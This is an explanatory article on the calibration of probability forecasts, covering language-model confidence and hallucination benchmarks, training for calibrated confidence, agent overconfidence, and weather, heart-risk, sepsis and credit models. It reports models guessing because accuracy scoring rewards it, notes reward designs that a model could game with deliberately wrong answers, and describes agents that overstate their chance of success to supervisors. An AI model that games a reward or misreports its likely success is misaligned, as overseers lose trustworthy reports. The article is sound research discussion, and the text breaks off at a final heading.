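A model's stated confidence need not match how often it gives an answer, because it can answer A every time and still say "60%". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2023 study in which the stated confidence of post-trained models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it was still too high when the prompt was simple.

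### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom were at OpenAI, proved in a 2025 paper that pretraining produces some hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, even when the training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the probabilities the model assigns to text are calibrated in a weak sense. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. Those probabilities are calibrated, but any date the model writes will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

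Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", even when it would be a better answer than a guess. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

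They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining earns zero, and answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) These are the same odds that weight false positives in net benefit.

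In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how much the scoring matters. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows are calculated from their figures.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| Not answered | 63.2 | 2.6 |
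| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

The o4-mini model had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt said that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

The paper also reports February 2026 tests of four stronger models on the same questions, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

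| | Accuracy, scoring not stated | With the check | Score at a stated penalty of 1 | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on scores that include the penalty. Without the check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so fewer than 75% of the answers it chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. All four were therefore overconfident at the thresholds that matter most in risky work, even when the prompt explained the scoring.

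These results show that scoring models on accuracy favours guessing, but they don't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when nobody mentions one.

Calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence, while a model that is always right and always states 0% has the largest calibration error possible. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5, a model from 2026, as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but a model can hallucinate less and still state the wrong percentages.

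### Hard questions in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. The calibration error is a root-mean-square version of the ECE, which gives large gaps more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging them. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Scale's results as of February 2026, some of which appear below. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give an upper limit on the model's average confidence, since the average gap is never larger than the root-mean-square gap.

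| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 89% |

In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was right 25.3% of the time, with a calibration error of 50 points. By November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' page for the exam was right 54.8% of the time, with an error of 39 points. Much of the improvement in calibration could come from higher accuracy with no drop in confidence, since a model with 94% confidence in every answer would have the same 39-point error at that accuracy. The second entry was better calibrated. It was right 46.5% of the time with an error of only 20 points,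 so its average confidence was at most 67%.

The test also exaggerates overconfidence because its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. A model that is 80% confident on each of 1,000 candidate questions and right on 800 of them is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers drop the 800 questions it got right, it is left with 200 on which it is 80% confident and always wrong. Newer models were not used to select the questions, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated the share at around 30% for the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

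As a model's accuracy rises, its average confidence can exceed that accuracy by less, because confidence can't go above 100%. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 80.2% correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. Their average confidence on this set can therefore exceed their accuracy by at most about 20 and 28 points, respectively.

The results are better on questions that nobody had selected to defeat models. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on physical situations, precise calculations, exact words in famous books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They asked each of 15 models every question three times and used the Brier score to compare the models' stated confidence with whether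 their answers were right.

| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated in the main results | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | not stated in the main results | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | not stated in the main results | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not stated in the main results | 0.367 |

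The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed the volunteer, but they compare Brier scores, which depend on knowledge as well as confidence. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time. Always stating 70.5% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.208, and the volunteer's varying confidence cut that in half. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy, constant confidence would give a score of 0.143, and the model's own confidence cut this by only 28%. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative than Gemini's, even though Gemini's Brier score was slightly better.

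The benchmark's baseline is misleading for the same reason. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the models scored worse. But a perfectly calibrated model that was right 60% of the time and always said 60% would also score worse, at 0.24. Only Flash-Lite's score is enough to prove severe miscalibration. Uncertainty can contribute at most 0.25 to a Brier score, so miscalibration must account for at least 0.117 of Flash-Lite's 0.367. That is a root-mean-square gap of at least 34 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

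Some models were underconfident, including Claude Opus 4.6 on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give their confidence as 25% but were right far more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite work that found large differences in calibration between subject areas, so a hospital or law firm can't assume that either benchmark's results apply to its own questions.

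### Language models as forecasters

In forecasting, a model estimates the probability of an outside event, such as an election result, rather than the probability that its own answer is right. The outcome isn't known yet, so the model cannot have memorised it. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects Brier scores, where lower is better, from ForecastBench, a test on real questions. Superforecasters, people chosen for their strong forecasting records, scored 0.096 and members of the public scored 0.121. The best language model without access to human forecasts scored 0.136. A forecaster who always says 50% would score 0.25.

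These figures date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the figures are useful mainly as a starting point. Readers also can't tell from them whether the models' probabilities were too extreme or the models had less information than the superforecasters.

*Foresight Arena* compares models with prediction markets, where traders' bets set a price that works as a probability. It argues that prices in busy markets are close to calibrated, so a model can beat them only through better resolution, and only by 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. An advantage this small takes a long time to establish. If the market price is 50% on every question and a model correctly assigns 65% to half of them and 35% to the rest, its average advantage is 0.15² = 0.0225 per question, but the standard deviation of that advantage across questions is about 0.14. The model needs roughly 300 questions with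 known outcomes for an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward good percentages. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q after its reasoning. Writing c for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

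p² − (q − p)².

The first term grows with p, and the second is smallest when q equals p. So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

Each half of the reward is necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also requires a scoring rule with bounded values. The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with a correctly reported 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. A model would then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by giving any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

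The proof concerns the best possible model, and training may not get close to it. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning often made calibration worse, while RLCR substantially improved it with little effect on accuracy. RLCR also improved calibration on questions outside the training domain, where it beat separate classifiers trained to predict whether an answer was right. The models gave one answer at a time in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

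Later methods vary the training signal. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to state a percentage that reflected how often its repeated answers agreed. The preregistered method failed, and only a version devised afterwards worked. Even complete success would have taught the model to report its agreement rate, so it would state high confidence in misconceptions that it repeats every time.

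### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web or editing software. Small errors in its confidence about each step can compound into a large error about the whole task. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of success and all must succeed, the task succeeds 36% of the time. An agent that estimated each step's chance at 98% would overestimate the task's chance of success at 67%.

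Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task, and found overconfidence at every stage. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 1, it is worth letting the agent proceed only when its chance of success is above 50%. Someone who trusts the 77% prediction would let the agent proceed, expecting to gain 0.54 per task, but would lose 0.56 on average.

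An agent's stated confidence was best calibrated when Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs in the work instead of simply asking whether it had succeeded. A possible reason, given in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), is that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. In that paper, all three ways of prompting for confidence gave percentages above the success rate. A supervisor could still use these percentages to review the least confident cases first, but would need to recalibrate them before using them as probabilities.

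*Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence is little help in stopping a failing task early, when a supervisor would most like to stop it. Halfway through long tasks, the agents' average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 46 points. Since the ECE equals the difference between the two averages, the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level. Confidence began to separate successes from failures only near the end, when it was also better calibrated but still much too high. For one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the paper compared three ways of asking for confidence on two tests of finding obscure facts online and found the same pattern each time.

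Kaddour and colleagues got a different result for timing. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a review afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The results may differ because of the tasks, since an agent searching for a fact can often tell at the end whether it has found it, while finished software can look right and still contain a bug.

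Training has not yet closed these gaps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that RLCR and related methods all train confidence in a single output, and none trains an agent to predict whether a long task will succeed. Recalibrating an agent on past tasks may not be enough to show the supervisor which runs to stop. If the agent's confidence halfway through is nearly the same in runs that will succeed and runs that will fail, it would report about 31% for almost all of them after recalibration.

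## Records of probability forecasts in use: weather, medicine and credit

American weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965, and their record shows that people can keep predicted probabilities close to observed frequencies for decades. Heart-risk calculators, hospital alarms and bank models have been less well calibrated.

### Rain forecasts

*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed the American programmes and concluded that forecasters could give such probabilities "in a reliable manner", that is, with good calibration. Murphy and Winkler had also run experiments in Weather Service offices. One of these, described in *Subjective probability forecasting experiments in meteorology*, tested whether forecasters in St. Louis could tell which points in their area were more likely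 to get rain.

In a later and much larger test, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared 1.4 million National Weather Service forecasts with rain gauge readings at 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They report skill scores, the fraction by which the forecasts lower the Brier score relative to always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. They compare these with the scores Murphy and Winkler published in 1992.

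| Days ahead | Cool season, 1992 paper | Cool season, 2008–10 | Warm season, 1992 paper | Warm season, 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The 1992 figures come from a much smaller set of forecasts, so the lower one-day scores are not good evidence that forecasting got worse.

Skill depends on both calibration and resolution. The next table shows calibration separately for the warm season. Its last column is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes against the forecasts, calculated from the means, variances and Brier scores that Bickel and colleagues published. This slope has the same interpretation as the calibration slope, with an ideal value of 1.

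| | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Skill score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, 1 day ahead | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Weather Service, 3 days ahead | 15.8% | 21.9% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| The Weather Channel, 1 day ahead | 22.5% | 21.8% | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| The Weather Channel, 9 days ahead | 24.1% | 21.9% | −0.15 | 0.3 |

The Weather Service's one-day forecasts were about three percentage points too low on average, with almost exactly the right spread. Part of that shortfall arises because the website did not display forecasts of 0% and rarely displayed 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, as they thought most users would, but some blanks stood for 10%. Those blanks would explain the whole three-point gap only if they made up 30% of the forecasts. To explain the six-point gap in the three-day forecasts, they would have to make up 60%, which seems too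 many.

Most of the Weather Service's forecast values also failed a formal test of calibration, but the test was very strict. If forecasters say 30% on 20,000 occasions, they pass only if the observed frequency is between about 29.2% and 30.8%. The test also assumes that forecasts are independent, although one storm can bring rain to dozens of stations. Resolution was roughly ten times as large as miscalibration, so someone deciding whether to pour concrete would have gained far more from forecasts that better distinguished wet days from dry ones than from improved calibration.

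The Weather Channel's nine-day forecasts were on average only two percentage points too high, but their slope was 0.3, so when a forecast was 20 points above the average, rain was only about six points more frequent than usual. Forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day would have been more accurate than taking these forecasts at face value. According to Bickel and colleagues, the company's human forecasters adjusted the computer's forecasts for the first six days but not for later days.

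Forecasters can keep more distant forecasts calibrated by staying closer to the overall frequency when they know less. Weather Service forecasters did this. The variance of their warm-season forecasts fell from 0.062 one day ahead to 0.037 three days ahead.

### What weather forecasters have

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) proved in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who know the outcomes of all earlier events when they make each forecast always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

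Suppose a doctor thinks that a new infection kills either 20% or 80% of patients, and considers both equally likely. If the doctor has to give forecasts for 100 patients in advance, each forecast must be 50%, even though the doctor expects about 20 or about 80 deaths, not 50. A doctor who learns what happened to each patient before assessing the next will soon give forecasts close to 20% or 80%. The theorem covers only how well calibrated people expect to be, so someone with bad enough beliefs can get feedback and still be miscalibrated.

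Forecasters also get many cases. One station supplies 365 one-day forecasts a year, and a national service can pool hundreds of stations. The event has a fixed definition, such as measurable rain in a gauge during a given 12 hours. And the forecast can't change whether it rains.

The first complete outcomes for a ten-year heart-risk model arrive ten years after its first predictions. By then, doctors have treated many of the patients because of those predictions.

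### Heart disease: the same ranking, different risks

Miscalibration can change how many people are treated. The two British heart-risk models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, have nearly equal AUCs, but NICE Framingham, whose AUC is slightly higher, overestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that at the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. At least 96 men in every 1,000 would therefore get a different recommendation depending on which model their doctor used.

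The problem also occurs outside Britain. *Discrimination and calibration performances of non-laboratory-based and laboratory-based cardiovascular risk predictions* (Alemu, Alemu and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine studies of heart-risk equations in 46 cohorts that were not used to build them. The median c-statistic was a respectable 0.74, but Framingham equations that had not been recalibrated overestimated risk in Australia, Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

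*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same 79,497 adults from the Kailuan community in northern China, recruited in 2006 and 2007 and followed for ten years. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) are the American standard from 2013, and PREVENT is the American Heart Association's 2023 replacement. Chinese researchers developed China-PAR in 2016. The C-index is a version of the AUC for events that happen over time.

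| | C-index, men | C-index, women | Events per 100 predicted, men | Events per 100 predicted, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 0.675 | 0.735 | 65 | 85 |
| China-PAR | 0.685 | 0.738 | 82 | 52 |
| PREVENT | 0.685 | 0.737 | 129 | 103 |

The PCE and PREVENT have nearly equal C-indices but predict very different risks. The median man's predicted ten-year risk was 6.8% with the PCE and 3.6% with PREVENT.

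Li and colleagues describe the PCE as overestimating men's risk by 34.9%, meaning that 34.9% fewer events occurred than predicted. The predictions were therefore about 54% higher than the observed frequency. By the same arithmetic, China-PAR's predictions for women were nearly twice the observed frequency, and PREVENT's predictions for men were about 23% too low, although the paper gives the underestimate as 29.4%.

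China-PAR was developed in China, but that did not make it safe to use there. Its developers relied on cohorts from 1998 to 2001, and Li and colleagues cite another recent Chinese cohort in which it *under*estimated risk, by 20% in men and 40% in women. Groups within China evidently differ too much for a single national correction to work for all of them.

Some of the PCE's error may come from the definition of the outcome. Li and colleagues counted heart attacks and ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery). The PCE also predict strokes from bleeding and deaths from coronary disease, so some of the predicted events may have happened without being counted. Statin use complicates such comparisons in richer countries but matters less here, because only 0.8% of participants took any lipid-lowering drug at the start.

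Recalibration helped. The PCE and China-PAR calculate

risk = 1 − S^exp(score − average score),

where S is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of the disease for ten years. Li and colleagues kept the weights that make up the score and, in one version, replaced S and the average with local values. If S rises from 0.90 to 0.94, someone with twice the average hazard goes from a risk of 19% to 12%. The corrected models matched the observed frequencies better in the 40% of participants whom Li and colleagues had held back for testing. These people came from the same community and the same years as the rest, so the result doesn't show that the correction would suit patients in Kailuan today.

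### PREVENT across ethnic and social groups

PREVENT leaves out race, which the PCE included, and its designers hoped it would work for everyone. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, tested it on 361,778 primary care patients in northern California. They fitted a straight line to the observed and predicted risks in about ten groups of patients. A slope below 1 means the predictions were too high, and a slope above 1 means they were too low.

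| | C-statistic | Slope, all cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Black patients | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Asian patients | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Asian Indian patients | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Chinese patients | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Filipino patients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

PREVENT was better at ranking patients by risk among Asian patients than among White, Black or Hispanic patients, but it overestimated Asian patients' risk. Its calibration also varied widely within the Asian group, from almost perfect for Asian Indian patients to a considerable overestimate for Chinese patients. Yan and colleagues conclude that the equations "accurately predicted" events across these populations, which is a generous description of a calibration slope of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.80).

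The data have two limitations. Nearly 340,000 otherwise eligible patients were excluded because they lacked a cholesterol test or some other required measurement, and people whose doctors order fewer tests may have different risks. Follow-up averaged only about eight years for a ten-year prediction, which can make predictions look too high. Patients of unrecorded race had the shortest follow-up, 6.6 years, and the lowest slope, 0.71. Short follow-up can't fully explain that low slope, because Black patients also had less than eight years of follow-up and their slope was well above 1.

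*Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) summarises two other American studies that found underestimates of risk in disadvantaged groups. Among 2.5 million veterans, the slope was 1.09 overall and 1.29 for Black veterans, and recalibration only partly closed the gap. Among 406,230 patients at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients, people in the poorest neighbourhoods, and those with Medicaid or no insurance.

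Harris and colleagues suspect that other causes of death are partly responsible. Someone who dies of an overdose can no longer have a heart attack, so PREVENT lowers each person's predicted risk to allow for deaths from other causes. It combines those causes into one category, in the proportions found in its original data. Harris and colleagues argue that this leads to underestimates where overdoses, suicides and injuries are unusually common compared with cancer.

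The effect seems too small to explain much of the gap. If a model predicts that 10% of a group will die of other causes over ten years, spread evenly, its predicted heart risk falls by about 5%, because those people are still at risk for half the period on average. Even if none of them died of other causes, the observed frequency would be only about 5% above the prediction, whereas it was roughly 29% above for Black veterans. Higher mortality from other causes should also leave fewer people to have heart attacks, which would make predictions too high. Unmeasured differences in cardiovascular risk seem a more likely explanation, and Harris and colleagues accept them as a competing one.

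Their criticism of how researchers measure the observed frequency is stronger. Suppose 10 people in 100 die of other causes early on, and 9 of the remaining 90 later have a heart attack. The true frequency is 9%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which the Duke study used, excludes the 10 who died and gives 9 in 90, or 10%. A correct prediction of 9% would therefore seem too low, and the error is largest in the groups with the most deaths from other causes. Li and colleagues used the same method in China, so the PCE's overestimate there may be slightly larger than it appears.

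### The coronary model in Innsbruck

A model for obstructive coronary artery disease gave predictions that were much too high when researchers tested it in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. The AUC was 0.69. A difference in event rates, which is often suspected when a model fails in a new place, does not explain this error. The model's developers used 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, of whom 31% had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. That difference might be expected to make the predictions too low.

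Given the 44% event rate, an intercept of that size implies an average prediction of about 65%. The model must therefore have predicted much higher risk for the Innsbruck patients than for its original patients, and most of that difference was not real. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the slope of 0.63, because a logistic regression fitted to more than 1,700 cases of disease should not overfit that badly. A difference in which patients doctors referred, or in how they recorded symptoms, seems more plausible, but the validation figures alone are not enough to determine the cause.

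Van Calster and colleagues show that re-estimating all the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the curve. This changes more of the model than shifting the intercept does, and it needs a large local sample.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme and often fatal reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the company that supplies many American hospitals with their record systems, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, from 2018, many without testing it on their own patients.

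*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about 12% of its alerts were correct. The researchers also judged its calibration to be poor, based on plots.

The developer, Epic, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to define who had sepsis and when. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 patients, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. That included predictions made after doctors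 had begun to suspect sepsis and order tests, when an alert is of little use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

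| | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off score | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version ranked patients better than the first at every site. It is harder to find out whether its scores match observed frequencies. Wong and colleagues put calibration plots in a supplement but gave no calibration figure or comment in the article itself. Ostermayer and colleagues reported no calibration measure for the first version. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays near Boston and also reported no calibration measure. They note that the score is "not an absolute probability", which may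 be why they did not check its calibration.

A nurse who sees a score of 37 may still read it as a 37% chance of sepsis, and the table allows a rough check. Every alerted patient scored at or above the cut-off when the alert first sounded. If those scores were accurate probabilities of sepsis during the stay, the percentage of correct alerts would be at least as high as the cut-off. It was lower at all four sites, by one percentage point in Michigan, three in Oregon, 12 at Emory and 15 at MetroHealth. In the Boston data, which came from a version without local tuning, 14.5% of patients who reached the cut-off of 25 had sepsis.

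The score's meaning also depends on a time limit that its users never see. At Emory, a quarter of the patients whose score reached 37 developed sepsis at some point in the stay, but when every such score was counted separately, only 4% came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. The same score can't be a calibrated probability of both events. Tuttle and colleagues found that counting by patient or by score affects discrimination too. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per patient and averaged 0.62 with repeated scores over the stay.

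An alarm can work without calibrated scores if each hospital sets its cut-off from its own outcomes. The cut-offs range from 14 to 37, so one hospital's may not suit another. At Michigan, MetroHealth's cut-off of 35 would miss many of the cases that a cut-off of 14 catches.

### Loan defaults and the financial crisis

Banks estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Since the late 2000s, many large banks have used these estimates to decide how much capital to hold against losses. The international Basel rules require these banks to compare the estimates regularly with actual defaults, while few hospitals have a comparable duty to check the predictions they use.

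The comparison is less informative than it seems because borrowers tend to default at the same time. Suppose 1,000 loans each have a 2% chance of default in an average year. If the defaults were independent, about 95% of years would have between 11 and 29. In the standard model of credit risk, each borrower's finances depend partly on luck and partly on the state of the economy. If the economy accounts for 15% of the variation, the share the Basel formula assumes for home loans, one year in 20 would have more than 62 defaults and the median year would have only 13.

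A bank with correct long-run estimates would therefore look too cautious in most years and badly overconfident in a few. More loans would hardly help, since ten years of data contain only ten observations of the economy. According to the rating agency Standard & Poor's, the default rate among companies with speculative-grade ratings rose from about 1% in 2007 to about 10% in 2009.

Whether such estimates are miscalibrated depends on the period they are meant to cover. The Basel rules require long-run averages, which can be right over a whole business cycle but wrong for a single year. A lender deciding on a loan in early 2008 needed the probability for that year.

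Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016) and found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. That is a large error when many loans have predicted risks of only 1% or 2%. The banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their official estimates implied. A weak economy may explain some of the error, but it can't explain why banks would charge for more risk than they reported. The capital rules can explain this, because a lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital. Unlike a proper scoring rule, they rewarded banks for reporting less risk than they believed.

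The largest errors were in forecasts for securities that had no record of defaults to check. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that Standard & Poor's gave the top-rated slices of pooled debt known as CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% defaulted. The estimates depended on how likely mortgages were to default together, which could not be determined from the calm years before 2007.

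### Comparing the causes

Van Calster and colleagues list the main reasons why predictions go wrong, and the records above suggest how much each one matters.

Different event rates are a common cause of miscalibration and the easiest to correct. University hospitals, for example, see more serious disease than regional ones, so a model developed in one will tend to be miscalibrated in the other. If nothing else differs, its predictions are all too high or all too low, and a new intercept corrects them.

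Overfitting makes predictions too extreme and lowers the AUC. It is most likely when developers have few patients, many candidate predictors or a very flexible model. It probably explains little of the failure of the big cardiovascular models, whose developers had thousands of events. Yet one of these models, the PCE, had a calibration slope of about 0.65 in both sexes in the Kailuan cohort, so a low slope in a new population is weak evidence of overfitting.

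Measurement problems can make predictions too high or too low. Laboratory kits give different values for the same blood sample, and two doctors can judge the same ultrasound image differently. In the sepsis and heart studies, the definition of the outcome seems to have mattered at least as much as these problems. Recalibrating a model to billing codes would only improve its predictions of those codes.

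Drift is a gradual change in the patients, their treatment or the event rate. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of European fertility clinics, which began transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more of them, so an older model's estimate of the chance of a birth may no longer be accurate. If heart disease becomes 3% less common each year, a calibrated model's predictions will be about 84% too high after 20 years. Drift probably explains much of NICE Framingham's overestimate in Britain, since the Framingham equations are based on Americans followed mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, when heart disease was far more common.

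Drift is also the hardest of the four to detect in a ten-year model. A weather service can notice a new bias within a season, but researchers can count ten years of outcomes only for patients who entered the study at least a decade ago.

Lenders can cause drift themselves. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied American subprime mortgages in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015). As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they gave less attention to information investors could not see, such as a borrower's job security. New borrowers became riskier than earlier ones with the same recorded details, so a model fitted to the earlier loans predicted too few defaults.

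### What the records cannot show about harm

NICE Framingham would have selected 96 more men per 1,000 than QRISK2. To measure any resulting harm, researchers would need to know how many of those men took the drugs, how many had side effects and how many avoided a heart attack. Net benefit assumes that doctors follow the threshold, but records of predictions and outcomes seldom show whether they did.

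The harm from a badly calibrated sepsis alert also depends on whether hospital staff act on it. Staff who ignore it may be little more than annoyed, but staff who obey it may give antibiotics to many people who don't need them. Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths. Comparing hospitals that use the model with hospitals that don't would not isolate the model's effect either, because the hospitals differ in many other ways.

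Records can also omit the people a prediction harmed. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model can have a perfect record on approved loans even if it rejects thousands of creditworthy applicants.

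## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A high predicted risk of heart disease leads to treatment, which makes heart disease less likely. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk without treatment, and because of that prediction they all get a drug that halves the risk. About 100 of them develop heart disease instead of 200. Anyone who compares the predictions with the records will conclude that the model overestimates risk by ten percentage points. To avoid this mistake, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends evaluating such models against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment.

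To apply the threshold H/(H + B), doctors also need to know a patient's risk without treatment, because B is the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have had the event. But hospital records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received.

### Which risk a model predicts

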